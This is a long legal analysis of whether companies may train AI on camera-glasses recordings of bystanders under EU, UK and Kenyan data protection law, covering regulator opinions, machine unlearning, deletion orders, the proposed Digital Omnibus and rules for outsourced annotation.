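Five months before the opinion, the Hamburg authority (HmbBfDI) had reached the opposite conclusion, that language models store no personal data. Its discussion paper, *Large Language Models und personenbezogene Daten*, bases this on how the models process text. Software splits "Mia Müller" into the fragments "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and the model learns only how such fragments relate to one another. In the authority's view, these relationships are not information about Mia Müller.

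The authority knew that researchers had extracted training data from models, but it argued that such attacks take disproportionate effort and may be illegal. One team had reported spending $200, but that covered only the 25 million queries, not the expertise or the comparison with nine terabytes of text. The authority concluded that people could demand access, correction or deletion for a chatbot's inputs and outputs but not for the model itself, and that unlawful training would not make later use of the model unlawful.

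The argument about fragments is weaker for pictures. Stable Diffusion returned a nearly identical copy of a Wikipedia portrait of the evangelist Ann Graham Lotz when researchers entered her name. Hamburg's paper covers only language models, but its point about effort could apply to other models too.

The HmbBfDI has since replaced its theses with the board's opinion, which it now applies, according to its *34. Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz* (2026). It concentrates on safeguards against extraction in the finished AI system. It also notes that companies can hardly prove the lawfulness of training data taken from the open internet. A maker of glasses that trains on its own customers' recordings has less of an excuse for lacking that proof, because it collected the recordings itself.

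### If the training was unlawful

The consequences of unlawful training depend on whether personal data remain in the model and who uses it. The EDPB distinguishes three cases:

- The company that trained the model uses it, and personal data remain in it. Regulators decide case by case whether the original breach also makes the use unlawful.
- Another company uses the model, and personal data remain in it. That company should have checked where the data came from and whether a court or regulator had found a breach.
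- The developer made the model truly anonymous before anyone used it. The GDPR then does not apply to running the model, so the original breach does not affect its use.

The last case gives companies an incentive to claim that their models are anonymous, but the board says a claim is not enough. Regulators can still punish the original breach. They can fine the company, or order it to erase part of the data or, if that is impossible, the whole dataset or the model. They have to weigh the harm and the number of people affected against the cost, and may accept retraining instead.

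### Deleting, retraining and unlearning

Deleting a recording keeps it out of future training, but if the company builds its next version from a model already trained on that recording, the new version may retain some of what the old one learned. An output filter can stop an assistant from repeating a name, but the name may remain in the model's parameters, where someone with direct access might be able to extract it.

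Retraining a model without a recording removes the recording's influence completely, but it is expensive. Nasr and colleagues put the cost of training one large diffusion model in the millions of dollars. Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a cheaper method in 2021, in which the developer divides the data into, say, 20 parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. Deleting one recording then requires retraining only one of the 20 models. But each model learns from much less data, which can make the combined system worse, and the developer has to set up the method before training.

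Machine unlearning adjusts a trained model to try to remove the influence of chosen examples. A common method reverses the training step to increase the model's error on those examples. Success is hard to verify because the model may still be able to produce an answer it has stopped giving.

In a 2025 study by Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues, language models put through unlearning with methods meant to keep them useful retained on average 21% of the knowledge they should have lost. The share rose to 83% when the team rounded the models' parameters to save memory, as developers often do to fit a model onto a phone. The methods had changed the parameters so little that the rounding undid much of the change.

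Ma and colleagues tested unlearning on models that combine vision and language. They taught the models invented private details about artificial faces, then tried four methods of making the models forget those details. All four had limited success, and stronger forgetting made the models less useful. Making a model forget a real bystander would be harder, because the researchers knew exactly which examples to remove.

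### Orders to delete a model

The best-known early order to delete models came in the United States, against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. In January 2021 the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the company had misled users about face recognition, which was on by default for most of them, and had used faces from their photos to develop technology that it sold to businesses. Everalbum settled without a fine and agreed to delete the photos of users who had closed their accounts, the face data of users who had not consented, and the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos. The 2023 Ring order also required the deletion of models.

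People's photo albums contain their friends and relatives, many of whom had probably never used Ever. The settlement helped them only indirectly, because it depended on what the company had told its users and whether those users had consented. A company can also delete only the copies it controls, and nobody can recall a model like Stable Diffusion from everyone who has downloaded it.

### Proving that one is in the data

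The EDPB confirms that people can ask a company to delete data it processed unlawfully. To do so, a bystander usually has to show first that the company has the data. Membership inference offers little help because it requires a copy of the recording, which a passer-by doesn't have, and often access to the model's inner workings.

Even with both, the result may prove little. Suppose someone uses Nasr and colleagues' best attack, which detects 44% of training pictures and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. If the company trains on 1% of the pictures it receives, about 81% of the pictures the attack flags were in the training data. If it trains on 0.01%, only about 4% were. The 1% and 0.01% are the invented shares from the earlier estimate of scale, and a bystander would not know the real one.

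Jie Zhang, Das, Kamath and Tramèr argue in a 2024 paper, which the EDPB's opinion cites, that membership inference cannot prove that a company trained a model on someone's data. To show that false alarms are rare, a person would need versions of the same model that had not seen the data, and only the developer could make them. Extracting a recognisable copy would be far better evidence, but it rarely works for a picture that appears only once in the training data.

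Regulators have better options. The board points out that they can order a company to erase unlawfully processed data even if nobody has requested it. They can also demand the training records, so they would not have to infer from the model's behaviour whether it was trained on pictures of passers-by.

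## European law on training with recordings of non-users

Regulators in the EU can order a company to erase data it processed unlawfully, so bystanders need to know when training on their pictures is unlawful. The following case applies the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) step by step.

A woman in Lyon wearing camera glasses asks the assistant, "What's that building?" The glasses take a picture, which also shows a man crossing the street, and the company that runs the assistant answers from its servers. The answer is wrong, so the company later picks the picture for training. Because the man's face is recognisable, the picture is his personal data, even though nobody at the company knows his name.

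### Who is responsible at each step

In its statement of 13 October 2026, the EDPB explained how it divides responsibility for smart glasses. Rijo points out that the eight-page text is not a set of guidelines, names no manufacturer and binds no company. But the national authorities that make up the board also handle complaints about the glasses, so companies can expect them to follow the statement.

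For the EDPB, the controller is whoever decides on the purpose and means of a particular step, so the answer can change as the picture moves on:

| Step | Who decides | Position under the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| The woman asks and the glasses take a picture | The woman, within limits the manufacturer has set | Exempt if the use is purely private, otherwise a controller |
| The assistant analyses the picture and answers | The company | Controller, even if the woman is exempt |
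| The company keeps the picture and people review it | The company | Controller |
| The company trains a model on it | The company | Controller, for a new purpose |

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, reasoned in a similar way in 2019. Fashion ID, a German online clothes shop, had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website. The court held the shop jointly responsible for collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did with the data afterwards. A wearer who is not exempt may therefore share responsibility for the upload, but probably not for training that she doesn't control.

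The same approach undermines the position of doorbell makers that call the owner the controller and themselves only processors. A company that trains its own model on customers' clips decides on that purpose itself, regardless of its terms of service.

### The household exemption

The GDPR does not apply to people who handle data for a purely personal or household activity. The European Data Protection Board's examples are sharing a photo only with a friend or relative and using smart glasses to translate a conversation in a private setting. The board reads the exemption narrowly and cites three rulings by the Court of Justice.

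In *Lindqvist* (2003), a volunteer in a Swedish parish wrote about her colleagues on a public web page. The court held that publishing data to an indefinite number of people is not a household activity. It applied the same rule in *Buivids* (2019) to a Latvian who filmed police officers taking his statement and put the video on YouTube, but said the exception for journalism might protect him.

*Ryneš* (2014) matters more for unpublished recordings. After attacks on his home, a Czech man installed a camera that filmed his entrance, the public footpath and the house opposite. The court held that video surveillance covering even part of a public space is not a purely personal activity. The owner of a doorbell camera that films the pavement is therefore usually a controller.

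The woman in Lyon has a better claim to the exemption than the Czech homeowner. She took one picture out of curiosity and showed it only to the company, much as a tourist might with a phone. Glasses that sample pictures and sound all day, like the prototypes Meta is testing, would be much closer to the camera in *Ryneš*. The EDPB would treat the woman as a controller in any case if she posted the picture on a public account or wore the glasses for work.

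A person who loses the exemption has to follow the GDPR, including the duty to inform people, but the recording can still be legal. In *Ryneš*, the court accepted that protecting one's property and family can be a legitimate interest.

The exemption never covers the company. If the woman is exempt, the man has no GDPR claim against her and has to turn to the company, which he probably can't identify. He may still have claims against her under other laws. The EDPB notes that criminal, civil or labour law can apply even when the GDPR does not.

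### Which legal basis the company could use

A controller needs one of six legal bases for each use of personal data. A private company that trains AI can realistically rely only on consent, a contract or legitimate interests.

A company can't rely on consent from non-users because it has no relationship with them. The European Data Protection Board thinks their valid consent "would be difficult to obtain", according to SmarterArticles' *Smart Glasses Film Strangers* (2026), a blog article that quotes the board's statement at length. The board also rejects consent obtained after the recording, so a company can't collect pictures first and ask the people in them later. The user can't consent for a non-user either.

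A contract justifies using a person's data only if that person is a party to it and the use is necessary for it. The company has a contract with the woman but not with the man.

That leaves legitimate interests. To rely on this basis, a company must pursue a legitimate interest and need the data for that purpose, and the rights of the people concerned must not outweigh its interest.

The company would probably meet the first condition. In 2024 the Court of Justice held that a purely commercial interest can be legitimate, in a case about the Dutch tennis federation, which had passed members' data to sponsors for money. Improving an assistant should qualify too.

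It is more doubtful that the company needs the man's face. A model can learn the names of buildings from pictures with blurred faces, and blurring reduced accuracy only slightly in the ImageNet experiment. A company that wanted to teach a model where pedestrians are looking would have a better argument for using faces, but it would have to explain why pictures from paid participants, such as those in Ego4D, were not enough.

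The third condition is the hardest to meet because it depends partly on what people can reasonably expect. In a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority, the Court of Justice doubted that "product improvement" could outweigh the interests of Facebook's users, given the scale of the data use. A passer-by expects such use even less than a user does and has not seen any terms of service.

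The EDPB reached the same result for smart glasses. Because bystanders know so little, it considers the balance "particularly difficult to demonstrate" for AI training and for commercial uses beyond the service the wearer asked for. The board did not entirely rule out legitimate interests as a legal basis, but under its reasoning that basis is easier to justify for answering the woman's question than for training on the picture afterwards.

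This makes the lack of information the main obstacle, so better notice could in principle make training easier to justify. But someone who notices they are being recorded on the only pavement they can take to work still can't easily avoid it.

In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on posts that adult users had made public. The court accepted legitimate interests as a legal basis, partly because users could object or make their posts private. The man in Lyon has published nothing and has no setting to change, so the ruling helps a maker of glasses much less than it helps a social network.

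A company might also argue that training is only a further use of a picture it collected lawfully to answer a question. The GDPR permits further uses that are compatible with the original purpose, and the EDPB reminds companies of this test in its press release. The factors for judging compatibility include the link between the two purposes, the person's relationship with the company, the kind of data and the possible consequences. The woman might expect a company to learn from its wrong answers, but the man has no relationship with the company that could lead him to expect this.

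### When a picture counts as sensitive data

The GDPR gives extra protection to special categories of data, including data about health, religion, ethnic origin, political opinions and sexual orientation, and biometric data used to identify someone. A company that relies on legitimate interests to process such data also needs an exception, such as explicit consent, or has to show that the person has manifestly made the data public.

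A photograph of a face becomes biometric data only when software turns the face into a template in order to recognise the person. Software that just finds faces in order to blur them does not identify anyone. The law is an obstacle to an opt-out registry that compares every face with a list, because the comparison would identify people.

Other details can make a picture sensitive even without face recognition. The man in Lyon might be using a wheelchair, wearing a kippah or leaving an HIV clinic. The Court of Justice reads the categories of sensitive data broadly. In *Lindqvist*, it treated the remark that a colleague had injured her foot as health data. In a Lithuanian case in 2022, it held that the name of a person's spouse was sensitive if it could reveal the person's sexual orientation.

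If every hint of sensitive information in a street picture counted as sensitive data, a company could hardly process such pictures at all. The case between Meta and the competition authority suggests a similarly strict reading, because the court held that data collected together falls under the ban on processing sensitive data if it contains even one sensitive item that can't be separated from the rest.

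Companies object that they are not looking for such details. The Cologne court was sympathetic to this argument and drew on an earlier ruling about search engines, which have to deal with sensitive data mainly when someone complains. The EDPB is stricter. According to Europrivacy, it said in draft guidelines, open for comment until 30 October 2026, that there is no general exemption and that companies must examine whether the Court's reasoning fits their own case.

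### What Hamburg expects of wearers

According to PPC Land, Hamburg's data protection authority concluded in September that wearers, as well as Meta, are legally responsible for getting permission from the people around them.

Authorities in Norway and France had earlier published similar recommendations, which largely left it to wearers to tell people nearby and avoid intimate situations, according to the IAPP's *A view from Brussels*.

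Hamburg and the EDPB can both be right, because they emphasise different steps. A wearer who films strangers outside the household exemption needs a legal basis for filming, and Meta needs its own for whatever it does later. But the two positions have different practical consequences. Wearers can easily follow Hamburg's rule at a dinner with four friends, but following it on a crowded street is nearly impossible. Wearers who took it literally would have to switch off the assistant's camera functions in most public places.

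Hamburg treats training as a separate intrusion, which also matters to a wearer who leaves training switched on. A friend who agrees to be in a picture taken to ask about a menu has not agreed to its use in training.

The industry's replies mostly concern the device. After Paris prosecutors announced investigations in September into the filming of women on the street, Meta said it had taken several steps to stop people from tampering with the recording light, SmarterArticles reports, citing AFP. Bitkom argues that some devices never store the images they process. This is a good answer where it is true, but it does not help a company that keeps pictures for training. Meta's new opt-out leaves the decision to the wearer. Google avoids most of the dispute by promising not to train on these pictures.

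### The duty to inform

Under Article 13 of the GDPR, a controller that collects data from a person has to inform that person immediately. Article 14, which covers data from other sources, gives the controller up to a month and excuses it from informing people individually if this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Makers of camera glasses would much prefer to fall under Article 14, because they have no way of contacting passers-by.

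The Court of Justice decided a similar dispute, case C-422/24, on 18 December 2025. Stockholm's public transport company had equipped its ticket inspectors with body cameras. The cameras recorded pictures and sound throughout a shift and soon overwrote the recording unless an inspector saved it (Pingen, 2026, *ECJ Clarifies GDPR Information Duties for Body Cameras in Public Transport*). The Swedish data protection authority had fined the company 16 million kronor in 2021 for several breaches.

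The dispute was about whether a camera collects data "from" the passenger. The court's adviser, Advocate General Medina, thought it does, because observing people collects their data directly even if they do nothing, according to PPC Land's *Body cameras require immediate disclosure under GDPR, EU court rules*. The court agreed and applied Article 13.

According to the Court of Justice of the EU's press release *GDPR* (2025), a warning sign can give the most important information and the rest can be in an easily accessible place, so inspectors do not have to recite a privacy policy.

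If Article 13 also applies to the picture from Lyon, the company can't claim disproportionate effort, because the article's only exception is for people who already have the information. The company could reply that it got the picture from the woman, whereas the transport company filmed passengers through its own staff. This argument is reasonable for an old photo that a user uploads, but weaker for glasses whose software automatically takes a picture to answer a question, because the company then plays a large part in collecting it.

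A ticket inspector can wear a sign, and passengers know which company they are travelling with. A passer-by sees an ordinary pair of glasses. The EDPB admits that privacy notices are neither sufficient nor appropriate for people in this position, and wants makers to build the warning into the device. Its suggestions include:

- lights that people can see in many lighting conditions
- a sound such as a shutter click
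- spoken commands, so that people nearby hear the wearer start a recording
- alerts on the phones of people who have asked for them
- frames that look different from ordinary glasses

The glasses should not be able to record while something covers the light. The board also notes that people may mistake a white light for a reflection, and that people with impaired vision may not see it. The man would not learn from any of the suggested signals that the company might train on his picture, though a phone alert could link to an explanation.

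Even if a court chose Article 14, the company would still have to provide some information. According to Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI*, the EDPB expects companies that can't inform people individually to publish detailed information about their sources and purposes. This comes from separate draft guidelines on collecting data from websites for AI, in which the EDPB also recommends letting people opt out before collection starts. A maker of glasses could publish such a notice, but few passers-by would look for it.

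### The right to object

Under Article 21, people can object when a company relies on legitimate interests, but they have to give reasons that relate to their own situation. The company must then stop using their data, unless it can show compelling grounds that outweigh theirs. If the data is used for advertising, people don't have to give reasons and the company always has to stop.

The man in Lyon could have good reasons, such as hiding from a violent ex-partner. But he first has to know about the recording, and the company has to find his picture. He might need to send the company a photo of himself along with the time and place of the recording.

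An invented example shows how few people the right to object can reach. Suppose that one in five bystanders notices the glasses and understands what their light means. If one in 20 of these people knows about the training, and one in ten of those who know objects, the company receives one objection for every 1,000 people it records. The right to object can help determined people, but it can't make up for the missing legal basis for everyone else.

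### The proposed data omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing some of these rules through the Digital Omnibus, a package that includes amendments to the GDPR. A new Article 88c would state that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. They would still have to show that they need the data and to balance their interests against those of the people whose data they use, according to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*. In return, people would get an unconditional right to object.

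In the Council of the EU, where the member states negotiate their common position, a draft of 15 April 2026 rejected Article 88c outright, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. Five weeks later, a new draft again allowed AI companies to rely on legitimate interests, as Tar and Newman (2026) reported. On 21 October the Council agreed on its position, in which the provision is called Article 88bis.

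| | Current law | Commission's proposal | Council's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate interests for AI training | Possible, but disputed | Written into the law | Written into the law |
| Right to object | With reasons, and the company can override it | Unconditional | As in current law |
| Sensitive data in training sets | No special exception | New exception if the company can't reasonably remove them | Exception only for data that get in incidentally |

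Under the Council's text, companies must delete sensitive data that they find in a training set. If deletion is technically impossible, they must keep the data out of the model's answers and away from third parties (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*).

It is unclear how far this exception would help makers of glasses. Someone who trains on a million street pictures knows that some will show wheelchairs and headscarves, so these data are hard to describe as incidental. A draft from May also excluded data that companies collect through prompts, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*. A picture that the glasses send with a question is arguably part of a prompt. If the final law keeps this exclusion, makers of glasses could not use the exception for the pictures they would most like to train on.

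None of this is law yet. The European Parliament has to agree on a position before it can negotiate with the Council, and the two camps there were still far apart in early October, according to Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*. Parliament should reach a position in February 2027, as Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. In March, the EU's heads of government called for agreement on all such packages before the end of 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), but the EU will miss that date for the data package.

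### Arguments about the omnibus

Supporters want legal certainty. *AI Act amendments*, a guide by the software vendor SealMetrics, argues that developers can't ask everyone in a large dataset for consent and have no contract with most of them. If it is also unclear whether they can rely on legitimate interests, they may develop their products elsewhere. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that Irish ministers, who led the final negotiations in the Council, promised lower costs and more innovation with the same high standards.

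The privacy group noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that the Council's text would make almost any use of personal data lawful as long as it happened "in the context of AI", including the use of data about people who were never customers. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, calls this "digital expropriation" and thinks it would mainly benefit large American companies, because few European ones have as much data.

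The main disagreement is whether companies would still have to weigh their own interests against those of the people concerned. Cornelißen says they would, because the new article refers to the provision on legitimate interests, which includes this test. noyb reads the text as assuming that the company's interests prevail. It also says the safeguards that the Council added only repeat duties that companies already have.

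If Cornelißen is right, the omnibus would change little for the man in Lyon. The new article would confirm that the company has a legitimate interest, which was never its main difficulty. The company would still have to explain why it needs his face and why he should have expected the training. beck-live's *Digital Omnibus* similarly argues that the Commission's proposal has limited practical value for AI in general, because companies can already invoke legitimate interests and the outcome depends on the case.

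If courts followed noyb's reading, the EDPB's conclusion about smart glasses would be much weaker. The new article's wording probably matters less than how regulators would use it. A company could cite the article as evidence that lawmakers want AI training to be possible, and a regulator would find it harder to argue that the balance almost always favours bystanders.

Kleanthi Sardeli of noyb told Soares that, under the Council's change to the right to object, people would have to justify their objections while companies could carry on using the data. This is already the law, so the Council's version would remove an improvement the Commission had proposed. In the invented example above, that improvement would have helped the one person in 1,000 who objects.

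Reports on Germany's role differ. Rudl reports that Germany voted against the Council's position together with Austria and Estonia, whereas noyb writes that Germany supported the text. The German government's objections mainly concerned cookies and trade secrets, so it may have voted against the package while agreeing with the part on AI.

### Courts and regulators in the EU

The most important case on AI training is in the Netherlands. On 26 November 2026, Dutch groups including Offlimits, which works against online abuse, and the consumer organisation Consumentenbond asked a court in Amsterdam to stop the sale of Meta's AI glasses. They also asked for changes to glasses already sold and a ban on training AI with recordings of people in the Netherlands, Soares reports. The court should rule by 24 December.

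Meta could comply with such a ban most easily by excluding every picture taken in the Netherlands. It would need to know where each picture was taken, and the ban would not protect a Dutch tourist photographed in Lyon. The ruling would apply only in the Netherlands, but judges elsewhere could adopt its reasoning, and the ruling would be a rare court decision on whether a company can train on pictures of people who have no account.

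The Dutch data protection authority has so far only issued advice. On 19 November it recommended that consumers not buy AI camera glasses for general use for now. The optician chain Hans Anders had already stopped selling Ray-Ban Meta glasses in its Dutch and Belgian shops in October.

In Germany, the Federation of German Consumer Organisations sued Ray-Ban on 24 November, arguing that buyers do not learn that using the glasses in public can break privacy law. The argument is consistent with Hamburg's position that wearers are legally responsible for getting bystanders' permission, since they need to know this before buying. The federation has also started proceedings against Meta over misleading advertising. Neither action is directly about training.

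In August HateAid filed a criminal complaint against managers at Meta, Ray-Ban, Oakley and four retailers. It also wants a German sales ban on one Ray-Ban Meta model. The network regulator considers the recording light clearly recognisable, which makes the case harder, though that view does not bind prosecutors.

Ireland matters more than any of these countries for a general decision on training. Meta's European headquarters are in Dublin, so the Irish Data Protection Commission leads most GDPR investigations of the company, and other authorities can act on their own only in urgent cases. This is why Hamburg published a study instead of issuing an order. The Irish and Italian authorities questioned Facebook about the first Ray-Ban glasses in 2021. In 2025 the Irish commission did not object when Meta began training on users' public posts, after the company had improved its notices and objection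 form. The commission does not appear to have decided whether Meta may train on pictures of strangers taken with the glasses.

Bystanders can complain to the authority in their own country, which passes the case on to Dublin, or sue in their own courts without waiting for a regulator. The Dutch groups chose to sue, which is likely to produce an answer much sooner. For a serious breach, regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover.

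Five governments, including those of France and Germany, also want the EU to agree on a common line on smart glasses, according to Soares. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said around the start of December that the glasses' benefits do not exempt them from EU law, and expressed confidence in the existing rules. A special law on smart glasses therefore looks unlikely soon.

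### The United Kingdom

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, with the same household exemption and the same test for legitimate interests. The omnibus will not apply there. Court of Justice rulings from before 2021, including *Ryneš*, still shape British law, but judges have to consider later ones, such as the body-camera case, only if they find them relevant.

In 2021 a British judge in Oxford applied these rules in favour of a woman whose neighbour had installed several cameras and a Ring doorbell. The judge objected particularly to the microphones, which could pick up conversations far beyond the neighbour's property. The case concerned the neighbour, so the court did not have to decide what Ring could do with the recordings.

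The UK Parliament amended the law in 2025 and listed some interests that need no balancing test, such as preventing crime and responding to emergencies. AI training is not on the list, so a company in the UK still has to weigh its interests against those of the people it records.

The Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator, allowed Meta to resume training on public posts in 2024 but said that it had not approved the practice and that Meta had to demonstrate compliance. The British inquiry into the glasses, which followed the Swedish report on annotators in Nairobi, could test whether training on recordings of people who never posted anything complies with the law. Meta's UK privacy policy does not rule out training on pictures of passers-by.

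## What the law asks of annotation vendors and their clients

Under the GDPR, a company that wants an outside vendor to label a stranger's picture needs a legal basis for training and a contract that limits what the vendor may do. If the annotators work outside the EU, the company must also follow the rules on international transfers. All of these requirements would apply if the company in the Lyon example sent its picture of the man crossing the street to a vendor in Nairobi.

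### When a vendor becomes a controller

The vendor is a processor if it labels the picture on the company's instructions. CNIL's *AI system development* gives the similar example of a provider that builds a training dataset to a client's precise instructions. A provider that receives only a goal and designs the AI system itself is a controller. A processor can choose practical details such as the labelling software, but under the EDPB's guidelines on controllers and processors, the client has to decide which data to use, how long to keep them and who may see them.

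Under Article 28 of the GDPR, a processor that starts deciding what personal data is used for becomes a controller for that use. If the vendor trains its own box-drawing software on the Lyon picture and uses the software for other clients, it needs its own legal basis and has to inform the man itself. It could hardly argue that he expected this, since even the woman wearing the glasses has probably never heard of the vendor.

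A contract may allow the vendor to use clients' data to improve its services. The vendor then becomes a controller for that use, and the client has to justify giving it the data. In 2022 CNIL advised that a client may permit such reuse only in writing, after checking that the new purpose is compatible with the original one. Someone also has to inform the people concerned, which is as hard here as it is for the device maker.

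### What the contract has to contain

Article 28 lists the terms that a contract with a processor needs. The duty to report a breach comes mainly from Article 33.

| Term | What the GDPR requires | What it could mean for the Lyon picture |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The vendor uses the data only on the client's documented instructions | Annotators label the building and do not describe the man |
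| Confidentiality | Everyone who handles the data has a duty of secrecy | The duty also binds temporary and home workers |
| Subcontractors | The client approves them and can object to new ones, and the same duties bind them | The vendor can't quietly pass the work to a gig platform |
| Audit | The vendor proves compliance and allows inspections | The client checks whether an annotator's account can download clips |
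| Deletion | The vendor deletes or returns the data when the work ends, as the client chooses | Backups and staff-monitoring screenshots go too |
| Breach notice | The vendor tells the client without undue delay | The client learns of a leak in time to act |

As well as signing the contract, the client has to check a vendor before using it, because the law allows only vendors that offer sufficient guarantees. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that regulators can fine a controller for what a processor does on its behalf, unless the processor acted for its own purposes or in a way that the controller could not reasonably have agreed to.

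It is not always clear who counts as a subcontractor. A freelancer on a gig platform may work under the vendor's direct authority, like an employee, or independently enough to count as a subcontractor and need the client's approval. Neither the vendor nor the client has approved someone who works through a borrowed account.

The confidentiality term protects the people in the recordings and does not require annotators to keep quiet about the vendor's mistakes. An annotator could report, without describing anyone, that blurring often fails in dark rooms. Sama's workers reportedly signed much broader agreements.

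The deletion term should have taken effect at Sama when Meta ended its contract in April 2026, but there appears to be no public account of what happened to any recordings Sama still held. Deletion could destroy evidence that Kenya's regulator needs.

### Kenya and the EU's transfer rules

The GDPR allows transfers of personal data to a country outside the EU without further safeguards if the European Commission has adopted an adequacy decision, a finding that the country protects personal data essentially as well as the EU does. Kenya had no such decision at the start of December 2026. The EU and Kenya began talks in 2024 and announced on 16 November that they had concluded the technical part. According to the European Commission's *EU and Kenya hold successful digital dialogue*, both will now begin their formal adoption procedures.

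On the EU side, the Commission has to publish a draft adequacy decision, obtain the EDPB's opinion and get the member states' approval. *EU and Brazil Mutually Recognise Data Protection Standards* (Kanstinger, 2026) reports that this took less than five months for Brazil, from September 2025 to late January 2026. If the Commission published a draft on Kenya in January 2027 and kept to that pace, the decision would come around June.

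According to Capital FM's *Kenya, EU conclude talks on landmark data adequacy deal* (2026), the deal should make it easier for Kenyan outsourcing companies to handle European data. The client would still need a contract with the vendor and a legal basis for training on the man's picture.

Until then, companies mostly rely on standard contractual clauses, which the Commission published in 2021 and the parties may not weaken. People whose data a company transfers can enforce many of the terms directly, even though they did not sign them. The man in Lyon could in principle sue the vendor in a French court, but he would first have to learn that his picture had gone to Nairobi.

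Since the Court of Justice's *Schrems II* ruling of 2020, the company also has to assess whether the law and practice of the destination country undermine the clauses. For Kenya, it would have to consider the state's access to data, because the country's Data Protection Act exempts processing necessary for national security or the public interest. It would also have to consider enforcement. *Enforcing data privacy in Kenya and Nigeria*, a comparison of the two countries' regulators, describes enforcement as inconsistent and short of capacity, but finds measurable progress in Kenya.

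When the assessment finds a problem, companies often encrypt the data. This works well for stored files that nobody abroad has to open, but an annotator in Nairobi has to see the picture. The EDPB has said it can't think of an effective technical measure for such cases if local authorities have excessive powers to access the data. Blurring the man's face before the transfer would help more than encryption.

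Meta's Irish subsidiary is responsible for European users' data from the company's glasses, according to TechCabal. The Decoder's *Meta sends private AI glasses footage to Kenya with few safeguards* reports that Petra Wierup, a lawyer at the Swedish data protection authority, said that if Meta is the controller, its protections must apply just as strongly to subcontractors outside the EU. Sending the recordings through the United States first would not avoid this duty, because EU rules on data transfers also cover onward transfers.

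### Viewing a recording from Nairobi

Under the EDPB's guidelines on transfers, a company subject to the GDPR transfers personal data when it makes the data available to a separate company outside the EU. Remote access is enough, so there is a transfer even if the recording stays on a server in Dublin and the vendor's annotators abroad only see it on a screen. If the company's own employee opens the same file on a business trip to Nairobi, there is no transfer, because no second company receives the data.

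The Irish regulator applied similar reasoning to TikTok in 2025, when it fined the company €530 million, mostly because staff in China could access European users' data remotely. The regulator found that TikTok had not shown that the data received equivalent protection there. TikTok challenged the decision in court.

Screen-only access makes theft less likely, and a transfer assessment can take that into account, but the vendor and its client still need the standard clauses.

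### CNIL's guidance on annotation

CNIL, the French regulator, gives the most detailed advice on annotation itself. It adopted the advice in July 2025, and the English text, *Annotating data* (2026), followed in January. The advice is a set of recommendations, but much of it explains duties the GDPR already imposes.

CNIL applies minimisation to the labels as well as to the recordings. A label is relevant if its link to the model's performance is proven or plausible enough. For example, labelling billboards can help a model that recognises traffic signs make fewer mistakes. Labels for the weather and time of day can also help developers find out when a model fails. CNIL is much more cautious about labels for names, religion and skin colour.

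This matters for the guest in the café who injects insulin. An assistant that only has to read menus does not need a description of the injection, though some general-purpose models benefit from descriptions of everything in a picture. An annotator who describes the injection creates health data as searchable text, which can be easier to link to a person than the picture was. CNIL warns that labels can make re-identification easier.

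The advice on quality aims at accurate models, but it also protects the people in the pictures:

- Labels should be objective and must not be degrading. A single word such as "drunk" may be wrong about the person, and the model may repeat the error.
- Annotators should be able to comment on the labels and the data, so that the organisation notices when its instructions need changing.
- The organisation should compare several annotators' labels and keep checking random samples.
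- It should review a dataset before using it for something new. CNIL's example is a set of vehicle pictures that a developer wants to use for detecting pedestrians.

For sensitive data, CNIL recommends annotating in-house, processing the data locally, encrypting it and restricting access more tightly. CNIL treats outsourcing as an additional risk, but Tesla's in-house team would also have needed those access limits.

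CNIL also expects organisations to tell people about annotation and, if a subcontractor's teams are outside the EU, about the transfer of their data. As good practice, it suggests naming the organisation that does the annotation and describing the annotators' pay, conditions and psychological support. People's rights over their data also cover the labels. If the man in Lyon asked for a copy of his data, the company would have to include the labels attached to him, and if it had to erase the picture, it would have to erase the labels too.

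These rights are hard for bystanders to use, for the same reasons that apply to the picture itself. A label can make the search easier, though, because a company could search the text for "man in a red coat crossing a street in Lyon" without using face recognition.

### Kenyan law and the regulator's response

Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 resembles the GDPR. The *Guidance Note on Artificial Intelligence*, which Kenya's Office of the Data Protection Commissioner issued in July 2026, requires contracts with AI vendors on much the same terms as Article 28 of the GDPR. Under the note, companies should also delete or anonymise training data after training unless they have a separate legal basis for keeping it.

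The Office of the Data Protection Commissioner's *Guidance Note on Emerging Technologies* (2026) gives the example of a farming company whose drones may film workers and residents. After a written assessment, the company could rely on legitimate interests as its legal basis for filming workers incidentally, but it should inform them and minimise the data, for instance by blurring identifiable people. The example concerns the farming service, not AI training.

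Both guidance notes say that they concern people located in Kenya. The Act also covers processors established in Kenya that handle data there, without specifying where the people in that data must live. On that reading, the man in Lyon could complain in Nairobi. This would matter more after an adequacy decision, because companies would no longer need the standard clauses that now give him rights against the vendor.

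Kenyan law also restricts the export of personal data. Draft guidance that was open for comment until 15 May 2026 applies to anyone who handles personal data in Kenya and sends it abroad, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of the Data Protection Commissioner closes consultation on draft guidance*. A vendor that returns labelled clips to its client may therefore be exporting personal data. The Act requires consent for processing sensitive data outside Kenya, and it counts family details and marital status as sensitive. Read literally, the Act would require a vendor to get consent from the woman in a bedroom video before returning the video to the client.

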